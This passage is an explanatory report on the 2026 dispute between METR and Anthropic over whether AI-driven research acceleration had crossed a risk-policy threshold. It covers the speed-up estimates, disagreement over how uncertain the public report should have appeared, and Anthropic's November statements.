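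Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The policy's other comparison, with the current pace as it would be without AI's help, makes the threshold harder to reach. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the rise from 15 to 29 points a year on Anthropic's internal index. In that case, the pace without AI would have been about 18, and 29 is only 1.6 times that. If AI accounts for the whole increase, the ratio is 1.9. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on the cause of the speed-up in two ways, because the cause also affects the baseline.

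### The dispute over the August report

A dispute arose in November over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier report, from February. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it fully.

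The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true value was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

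METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The two organisations therefore had similar best guesses and disagreed mainly about how much doubt the public version should have shown.

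No available measurement could distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from 2. METR's benchmark estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Readers can't tell how close an estimate is to the threshold if a report gives only which side it falls on. Publishing the estimate with its range would have let them judge.

Anthropic's position changed within weeks. In a stock-market filing on 2 November, it warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out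 that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

It makes sense to let expectations count, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is months old, and safeguards started then would come late. The safeguards planned for this threshold include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats, and both take time to set up.

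But outsiders can't examine the forecast behind the decision. The filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Unless Anthropic eventually publishes its forecast, nobody outside the company can check it against later results, as anyone can by comparing the August 2025 line with later ECI scores.
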